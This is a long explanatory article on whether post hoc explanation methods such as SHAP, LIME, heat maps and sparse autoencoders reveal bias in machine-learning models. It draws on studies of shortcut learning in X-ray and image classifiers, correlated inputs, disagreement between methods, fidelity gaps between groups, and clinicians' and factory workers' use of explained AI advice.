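total loss = prediction error + α × weight on identity words.

A higher α makes the model rely less on those words. With a penalty based on integrated gradients, the gap between the two racial groups in how often BERT missed toxic comments fell from 8.85 to 2.14 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only one point. But the gap in false alarms rose from 1.04 to 3.34 points, even in the version the researchers had tuned to reduce it.

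Other ways of reducing bias involved similar trade-offs. Training BERT on extra copies of comments with the identities swapped cut its average unfairness on race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but nearly doubled the gap in missed toxic comments. Penalties based on explanations usually balanced accuracy and fairness at least as well as these older methods.

Such a penalty might only hide a model's bias from explanations, so Wang and colleagues repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained with penalties. Occlusion and most of the size-based gradient methods worked about as well as before. Attention became much less reliable, especially when the penalty had used attention, and integrated gradients did worse after training with gradient-based penalties. An auditor should therefore ask which explanation method the developer used in training, and choose a different one. The researchers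 were trying to make these models fairer, so the result is weaker evidence about a developer who wants to deceive an auditor.

### Why comparing models fails

Wang and colleagues tested whether a manager could find the fairest version of a model by picking the one whose explanations put the least weight on identity words. They took seven versions of each encoder model and four of each decoder model, ranked them by average weight on identity words in a few hundred comments, and compared the ranking with unfairness measured on other comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness directly on the first set of comments. Direct measurement ranked the decoder versions perfectly and often took less computation.

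Detection within a model can work even though comparison between models fails, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the weights. In this invented example, two models each judge the same three comments:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: weight on identity word | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model A: unfairness (points) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
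| Model B: weight on identity word | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model B: unfairness (points) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Within each model, the weights rank the comments perfectly from least to most unfair. But Model B puts three times as much weight on identity words as Model A and is half as unfair, so a manager who chose the model with less weight on those words would pick the more unfair one. Wang and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in their experiment, because methods for reducing bias change how a model behaves and can also change the contributions shown in explanations.

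Their positive results also mostly concern paired tests. When they tried to predict which model would have the smallest gaps in accuracy, false alarms or missed toxic comments, the explanations did no better than chance. Measuring those gaps directly on the first set of comments did no better, perhaps because a few hundred comments are too few to estimate them.

### A model that treated asthma as protective

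Wang and colleagues chose in advance which words to look at. Others have found problems without such a list, by recognising them on sight.

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned readable rules from patient records, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

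The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers were sure that the networks, like the logistic regression, had learned that asthma was protective, and they knew several ways to correct this. But they worried that the networks might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could correct its asthma weight by hand.

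Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on data from the same project, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, along with a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. A doctor could look at each curve and see, for example, how predicted risk rose with age. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, an expert could delete or redraw the terms without retraining the model.

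Testing the model's accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients in those records did die less often. Somebody had to see the rule and know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The case is a good argument for transparency, but it supports readable models more directly than post hoc explanations, because the doctors were reading the model itself.

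### Source tags and hospital markings

Post hoc explanations exposed a similar problem in an image classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that labelled photographs very accurately. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model to divide its output among the pixels. For a picture of a horse, one model relied mainly on the horse and rider. The other relied on the lower left corner, where a text tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

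The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the second model's horse predictions, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

Looking at explanations one at a time was not always enough. The researchers had inspected explanations for all 20 types of object without noticing that the first model recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the edges of the picture to make it square. They found this only after using a program to group similar explanations. One group had high relevance along the borders, and changing the padding strongly affected the model's output.

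Medical models have used similar shortcuts. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Like earlier researchers, they took all of the positive X-rays from one collection and all of the negative ones from another, so a model could score well by recognising the collection instead of the disease. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

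Explanations showed which cues the models were using. Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the image, and the position of the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between positive and negative X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when they inserted a marker typical of the positive collection, and fell when they did the reverse. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds less.

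Testing on outside data had already revealed a problem but could not have identified it. Such testing may also miss a shortcut that works in both the original and outside data. For example, the models could use the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in the outside data too. The researchers' computer science department reported that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent (Allen School, 2021), so the study is evidence of a flaw in how researchers built them, not of harm to patients.

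Explanations can find such a shortcut even when nobody has recorded each image's source. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on top of PubMedCLIP, a general model of medical images. Its overall accuracy was 88.6%, with positive and negative cases weighted equally. But it raised a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19 in one of the two image collections, and made no mistakes in the other. An auditor testing outcomes could find this difference only by knowing which collection each image came from. Without using that information, the researchers' explanation method, which shows why a model treats two images as similar, pointed to written annotations on the X-rays.

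A model can rely on race or sex through the same kind of shortcut that the horse and X-ray models used, although those models were not disadvantaging a protected group. In all of these cases, the suspect cue was an input or image region that a person could recognise. Anyone can see writing in the corner of a photograph, and a radiologist knows that a letter beside the lungs is not a sign of infection. People also had to look at enough examples. According to Joseph Janizek, one of the X-ray researchers, the models might seem to behave well on a handful of images, and the problems become clear only over many.

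### Features inside language models

Researchers can also search a language model's internal features for a recognisable cue. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person can then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this method to two of Google's Gemma-2 models while the models processed hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. An auditor working from a list of identity words would not have found those associations.

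Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affected decisions by artificially increasing it while the models judged whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the equivalent feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. This shows that the models connect race with aggression, but the size of the effect partly depends on how strongly the researchers increased the feature, and an ordinary mention of race might have a much smaller effect.

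Switching the feature off reduced bias in a simple task. When the smaller model invented descriptions of patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. Switching off the feature was less successful on more realistic tasks, such as assessing risk from a patient's notes.

The same technique can miss racial bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on a language model that made credit decisions, and found no features with a recognisable racial meaning. Yet the model's decisions changed when the researchers directly altered its internal information about race. They suggest that this information may be spread across many features, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 features was too small to separate it. An auditor who looked only at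 the list of features could have wrongly concluded that race played no part.

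## Why do explanations miss bias that is there?

When inputs are correlated, an ordinary SHAP explanation may divide one input's importance among several others. Information about race can then be spread too thinly for anyone to notice, as it can be across the credit model's features. Explanations also miss bias when they approximate the model poorly for one group, when the person reading them doesn't know what to look for, or when the model's owner sets out to hide it.

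### Correlated inputs

Suppose a benefits agency's model gives a fraud score of 1 to every claimant with a prepaid phone and 0 to everyone else. Half of the claimants have a prepaid phone, and in the agency's records these are exactly the claimants born abroad. The model doesn't use place of birth, but an auditor includes it in the explanation to see whether it matters. A claimant who was born abroad and has a prepaid phone scores 1, which is 0.5 above average, so the SHAP values for phone type and place of birth must add up to 0.5.

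The shares depend on whether SHAP fills in unknown inputs independently or in line with the known ones.

| | Independent filling | Filling in line with known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected score, phone known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected score, birthplace known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected score, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution of phone | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Contribution of birthplace | 0 | +0.25 |

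With independent filling, learning that someone was born abroad leaves the expected score at 0.5, because the phone could still be of either kind. The other method fills in a prepaid phone, because everybody born abroad has one, so learning the birthplace raises the expected score to 1. Under that method, birthplace adds 0.5 if SHAP reveals it before the phone type and nothing if SHAP reveals it after. SHAP averages the two and gives birthplace a value of 0.25, even though the model never uses it.

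Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same arithmetic to argue for independent filling. They wanted an explanation to show what would happen if someone changed one input and left the others alone. Changing the birthplace on the agency's form would not change the result, so birthplace's contribution should be zero.

Either method can hide a bias. Independent filling gives birthplace a contribution of zero even though everyone the model flags was born abroad. The other method gives birthplace some of the contribution, but because it divides contributions among related inputs, it also shrinks the contribution of an attribute that the model does use. If the model flagged people by birthplace alone, and nine other inputs matched birthplace perfectly, each of the ten would contribute 0.05. A panel that listed the top three might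 leave out the only input the model used. Real inputs are rarely so closely matched, so the contribution usually shrinks less.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right way to explain a model depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit for the predictions when missing values were filled in independently of the known ones. It did get credit when they were filled in using correlations, because it correlates with the inputs. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the second method could expose a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its developers had removed, although a simple check of correlations could too.

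They then compared the two methods on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by contribution and replaced the top ones with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling, which gives credit only to inputs the model uses. The other method did better in a simulation where the aim was to find which 40 of 1,000 candidate genes affected a drug response. In that case, the researchers were using the model to learn about the disease, not trying to explain the model itself.

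An auditor looking for bias needs to know both whether the model uses birthplace and whether the inputs it does use carry information about birthplace. Independent filling answers the first question and the alternative answers the second, but neither is fully reliable. Independent filling can produce unrealistic people. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the alternative needs a second model of how the inputs are related, which may itself be wrong.

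A reader who sees a zero beside birthplace should therefore find out which method produced it. According to *Null importance* (2026), the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the method. Sarpong and Commey endorse a rule that every paper reporting Shapley values should name the version it used. The same rule would be useful for explanations that organisations give to claimants and borrowers, who are even less able than a paper's readers to work out the version themselves.

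### Different methods, different reasons

Data scientists who use several methods to explain the same output often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 nearly always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

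The interviewees did not expect the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. They did expect the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) ÷ k.

If LIME's top three inputs are income, sex and debts, and SHAP's are income, debts and age, the two methods agree on two of the three inputs, or 67%, but only LIME's list would alert a reader to possible sex discrimination.

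One study compared six explanation methods across four datasets and several types of model and found that they often disagreed. When 24 data scientists were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of their responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed that they did not know how to decide. An analyst who relies on a favourite method may therefore report in good faith that sex had little influence on a model's decisions, when another method would have ranked it among the most important factors.

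Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, looked at what such disagreements mean for bias. They trained neural networks on two well-known datasets, one to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and the other to predict whether German borrowers were good credit risks. They then compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the prediction.

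In the income model, LIME always showed being male as raising the chance of a high-income prediction and being female as lowering it. SHAP also showed being male as an advantage in every case, but being female counted against some women and in favour of others. LIME's results suggest that the model penalised women, while SHAP's suggest that it mostly favoured men. LIME's trend for working hours also reversed depending on whether the software first sorted the hours into four bands.

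Ruggeri and colleagues also checked whether the explanations could reveal individual biased predictions. They changed each person's recorded sex, along with "husband" or "wife" where it applied, and counted a prediction as biased if this changed it. This happened for 386 people in the income data and 28 in the credit data. An auditor could identify some of these cases from SHAP's contributions, but not from those of LIME or Anchors. In the income data, the sign of bias was an unusually large contribution from working hours, which an auditor looking only at the contribution of sex would have missed.

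They also used a second definition, which counted a prediction as biased if it differed from the predictions for similar people. None of the three methods could identify these cases. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers mostly counted people as similar when LIME gave their inputs similar weights, so LIME could hardly tell them apart. There were also only 1 to 44 such cases, depending on the definition of similarity.

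Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decision if the organisation changes its model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answers, using 24 datasets. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, SHAP ranked the inputs very differently for the two models (a rank correlation below 0.5). The rankings mostly agreed for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In one case, both types rated a defendant as high risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

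SHAP may still have been accurate about both models. Two models can give the same yes-or-no answer while producing different scores for different reasons, and accurate explanations of them should then differ. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about its replacement. Sex might contribute nothing in the model an auditor examined and a lot in the one the organisation later installed, even if nobody noticed a change in the decisions.

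In response to these disagreements, Sarpong and Commey emphasise that explanations which look alike may answer different questions, so an auditor should choose the question before the method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That would spare analysts some confusion, but several methods could agree and still miss the same bias. Choosing the question first seems the better remedy, because it lets the auditor tell which answer is relevant.

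### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation can also be accurate for most people and inaccurate for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on data about incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression and explained both with four methods. Two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, explained one prediction at a time, and the other two approximated the whole model with a simpler surrogate. They measured fidelity as the share of people for whom the explanation's yes-or-no answer matched the model's.

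The largest fidelity gap came from LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average for all students. The equivalent gap was 6.9 points for men and women in the income data, and under one point in the data on patients and defendants. The gap never exceeded 2 points when LIME explained a logistic regression, probably because LIME's explanation is also a weighted sum.

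Average fidelity gives no warning of this problem. It was above 85% in all of the tests of LIME and SHAP, which an auditor might well have accepted. In this invented example, it is 98%:

| | Group a (900 people) | Group b (100 people) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 630 (70%) | 40 (40%) | 30 points |
| Approved according to the surrogate | 630 (70%) | 60 (60%) | 10 points |
| Surrogate matches model | 100% | 80% | 20 points |

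The surrogate wrongly shows 20 refused members of group b as approved. An auditor who studied only the surrogate would find a gap of 10 points between the groups, when the real gap is 30.

Balagopalan and colleagues proved that this distortion follows a simple rule. If a person's error is the surrogate's output minus the model's output, then

surrogate's gap − model's gap = mean error in group a − mean error in group b.

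In the example, 10 − 30 = 0 − 20. The surrogate shows the gap accurately when its average error is the same in both groups, even if that error is large. When the average errors differ, it can hide a real gap or show one that doesn't exist.

The rule also shows that the figure of 21.4 points can overstate the error in a reported gap, because it counts every mismatch, whereas errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the surrogate had shown ten refusals as approvals and ten approvals as refusals, its fidelity for group b would still have been 80%, but it would have reported the gap correctly. For the law students, the difference in mean error between racial groups averaged 3.8 points, so LIME would have misstated the typical gap between two groups by about 4 points, not 21. The larger figure matters more to individual students, since those in the worst-served group were much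 more likely to get an explanation that did not match the model's decision.

The fidelity gaps were widest for the income and law-school models, which were also the least fair, so explanations were unreliable where they were most needed. This may be because the models could infer people's group from their other inputs and treat the groups differently in ways too complicated for a simple surrogate to copy. In the intensive-care data, removing inputs that carried information about sex made most of the gaps much smaller. Another possible reason, suggested by Popoola and Sheppard, is that a small group may have few similar cases around it in the data, which makes the model's behaviour there harder to approximate. This cannot fully account for the gaps, because the worst-served group was not always the smallest.

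SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the model's inputs, because its contributions always add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when it used only some of the inputs. Organisations often leave inputs out to make explanations readable, and each omitted input may matter more for one group than for another.

A version of LIME trained with extra weight on the cases it had first got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but did not close them. Reporting fidelity separately for each group is a more dependable precaution, and it takes little work for anyone who can run the model and knows each person's group.

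### Cues nobody thought to look for

The people who noticed source tags on horse photographs and letters on chest X-rays could see the suspect cue in the pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations still help when the examiner does not know what the cue is and may never see it.

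Researchers built faulty image classifiers on purpose so that they would know what bias an explanation should reveal. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. Before training, the researchers added a cue to every picture in one category. The cue was a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue to pictures from other categories switched its prediction to the marked category more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, the cue caused this switch less than 10% of the time.

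When an examiner knew about the tag and looked at pictures containing it, heat maps were fairly good at showing that the faulty model relied on it. For the hand X-rays, the faulty model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps of the sound model, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an examiner could have wrongly concluded that it relied on the tag too. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it. A blur has no clear edges to highlight, and it covers parts of the picture where an examiner might expect nothing of interest.

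The researchers also compared heat maps of the faulty and sound models on pictures without the tag. On the hand X-rays, similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They concluded that the maps gave no clear warning of an unknown cue. By their own scale, however, a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ for those three methods. But an examiner normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with.

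To see what people would do in practice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues and told the others nothing. The median answers were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
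|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores only lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as "striped pattern", so somebody has to suspect a cue before the method can test for it.

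*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may be effective. Both views could be right, because an explanation may contain a trace of the cue that a calculation can detect but a person would overlook. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, needed a program to find the padding cue in their explanations.

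These experiments used images, and the added cues were not protected attributes, but the same problem probably arises with bias. An auditor of a hiring model will think to check "she" and "women's", but may not suspect a sport, a hobby or a style of writing that is more common among women. An explanation might list "netball", but the auditor would have to know who plays netball to see the problem. A bias that depends on overall writing style is more like the blurred background, because there is no single word to highlight.

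### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some failures would remain even if explanations were computed perfectly and read carefully. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot, in general, show how a model would respond to a small change in one input.

Suppose a fraud model uses only age, and claimants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70. With a single input, SHAP's contribution is simply the person's score minus the average score. Three models might treat a 50-year-old and people of nearby ages as follows:

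| | Score at 48 | Score at 50 | Score at 52 | Average score, all ages | Contribution of age at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 56 | 60 | 64 | 50 | +10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Model 3 | 64 | 60 | 56 | 50 | +10 |

Getting older raises the score in Model 1, makes no difference in Model 2 and lowers the score in Model 3. The explanation is the same for all three, because it compares the 50-year-old with everybody else and not with people a little older or younger.

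The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the same contribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually present as strengths.

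An auditor wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves when input j moves within a distance δ of its present value, for example "the score does not change" and "the score rises". The auditor may use any rule that turns the explanation into a verdict. Specificity (Spec) is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models that fit the first description, and sensitivity (Sens) is its lowest chance of being right across all models that fit the second. The theorem is

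Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

Someone who ignores the explanation and says "the score rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on the explanation can guarantee a higher total.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and some of the comparison cases lie outside the range being tested. Second, the family of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near that input and follow simple straight-line patterns elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. The theorem does not apply when an auditor knows that the model is a plain weighted sum, because each feature then has the same weight everywhere.

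The guarantee concerns the worst case, and explanations might work better on models trained on real data. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They then used explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, probably because they depend only on the model's behaviour near the case being explained, but every method was close to guessing on images.

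The theorem applies to inputs that take many values, such as age, income or a postcode index. It does not directly cover an input with only two values, such as recorded sex in most databases, nor does it invalidate the arithmetic for splitting a gap between groups. But an auditor cannot safely read a contribution of zero for age as proof that the model would treat a slightly older person the same way.

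Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly by changing the input and running the model again. If the model's output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the auditor wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ, then n random trials never raise a false alarm and have a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the part in brackets is 0.6, and five trials give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of trials needed grows very quickly if several inputs have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 trials to get a sensitivity above 90%. A computer program can run that many, but only if the owner gives the auditor access to the model.

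### When the explanation is all there is

The failures described so far can happen without anyone intending to mislead. But researchers have also deliberately disguised models that decided by race alone, so that the LIME and SHAP explanations looked innocuous. According to Ruggeri and colleagues, LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that any method limited to a model's inputs and outputs can give identical explanations for a model that reasons in the same way about every group and for one that does not. They only sketch a proof, and it relies on models designed to deceive, so it does not show how often honest organisations produce misleading explanations. It does suggest that a regulator should not accept explanations that show no bias as proof of fairness from a company that has a reason to hide something.

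A borrower or claimant who has only the explanation can learn more from what it includes than from what it leaves out. If it lists sex among the reasons for a refusal, the person has good grounds to ask for an investigation. The listing is not quite proof that the model used sex, because some versions of SHAP give credit to inputs the model never uses, and heat maps can highlight a cue that a model ignores. The person learns very little when sex is not listed, because the model may use a proxy, the list may be too short, or another method may have ranked the inputs differently.

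A claimant could ask the organisation how the explanation method fills in unknown inputs, how many inputs the explanation omits and how accurate the explanations are for people in the same group. Most usefully, they could ask whether anyone has changed the protected attribute, run the model again and recorded the result. The explanation contains none of this information, and the claimant cannot check the answers without access to the model or its records.

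## Does an explanation help people catch a wrong or biased output?

Nurses, loan officers and benefits staff can often overrule a model, unlike the people being assessed. US regulators have hoped explanations would help these workers decide when to do so. The Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In experiments, explanations have improved people's decisions slightly on average. They have done much less to protect people from a biased model, and have sometimes led them to follow it more closely.

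An explanation can make decisions more accurate without helping anyone catch an error. Suppose a model answers yes or no and is right in a share a of cases. If staff follow a share r of its right answers and overrule a share s of its wrong ones, the share of their decisions that are right is

a × r + (1 − a) × s.

Take a tool that is right 80% of the time, and staff who follow 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. They make the right decision in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If an explanation persuades them to follow 90% of all answers, the figure rises to 74%, although they now catch half as many errors. But if the tool is right only 40% of the time for one group, the same change in behaviour lowers accuracy for that group from 44% to 42%. (These figures are invented.)

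### Small gains on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. Among 7,706 participants, those who saw an explanation beside the AI's answer did better than those who saw only the answer, by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). A random person with an explanation would outperform a random person without one about 52.5% of the time. People who had the answer and an explanation did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the answer.

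Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, here meaning flaws in its method that could distort the result, such as unclear randomisation or the exclusion of many participants. The average gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the overall gain fell to 0.07, which could be due to chance. Lists of influential inputs seemed to help more than counterfactual explanations, but that difference could also be due to chance.

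Haag's average measures overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether people got better at catching errors or only followed the AI more. It also combines very different situations. Five of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained answers accounted for most of the variation in results. A review of AI in medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, likewise found that explanations had positive and negative effects.

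### Factory workers and radiologists

Explanations helped much more in two experiments where people did tasks from their own jobs, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. All the workers saw a quality score from 0 to 100 for each board, and a random half also saw a heat map of the areas that looked abnormal. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All the radiologists saw a similar score, and half also saw a heat map.

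| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Model's right answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Model's wrong answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Accuracy here gives equal weight to pictures with and without a problem. In the factory, the median error rate with heat maps was about a fifth of the rate without them. If the groups were roughly equal in size, the gains are about 1.0 standard deviation for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, far above Haag's average.

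Most of the improvement came from people following the model's right answers more often. The model's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five pictures in each experiment. On average, factory workers with heat maps followed about ten more of the model's 195 right answers than workers without them, and caught about half an error more out of five. Radiologists with heat maps followed about four more of the 45 right answers and caught slightly fewer errors. With so few errors to catch, that drop may well be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that heat maps helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes.

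These gains may have been so large partly because the explanations were easy to check. A heat map of a circuit board shows a worker where to look, and the worker can see within seconds whether a component is missing. A loan officer who reads that an applicant's postcode lowered the score has nothing comparable to check. Members of the public who did the factory task online gained almost as much as the professionals, so being able to check the highlighted spot may matter more than experience. Workers could also gain a lot by following the model more often, because it was 95.6% accurate on its own and workers who saw only its score did worse than that.

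Heat maps do not always improve accuracy much, even for experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map could be due to chance. Some studies with favourable results could not have shown whether people miss errors. For instance, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice.

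### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested models that, unlike those above, were built to be biased. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each reviewed descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

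The clinicians diagnosed two cases without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. Six other cases came with predictions from either a normal or a biased AI model, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model assigned a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and areas outside the lungs. The researchers deliberately made the fault obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

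| Change from baseline accuracy, in percentage points | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Out of 100 diagnoses, clinicians got about 73 right unaided, 62 right with the biased model, and 64 right when heat maps also showed them that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. Healthcare Dive reports that the small improvement with heat maps was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, most of the drop in accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

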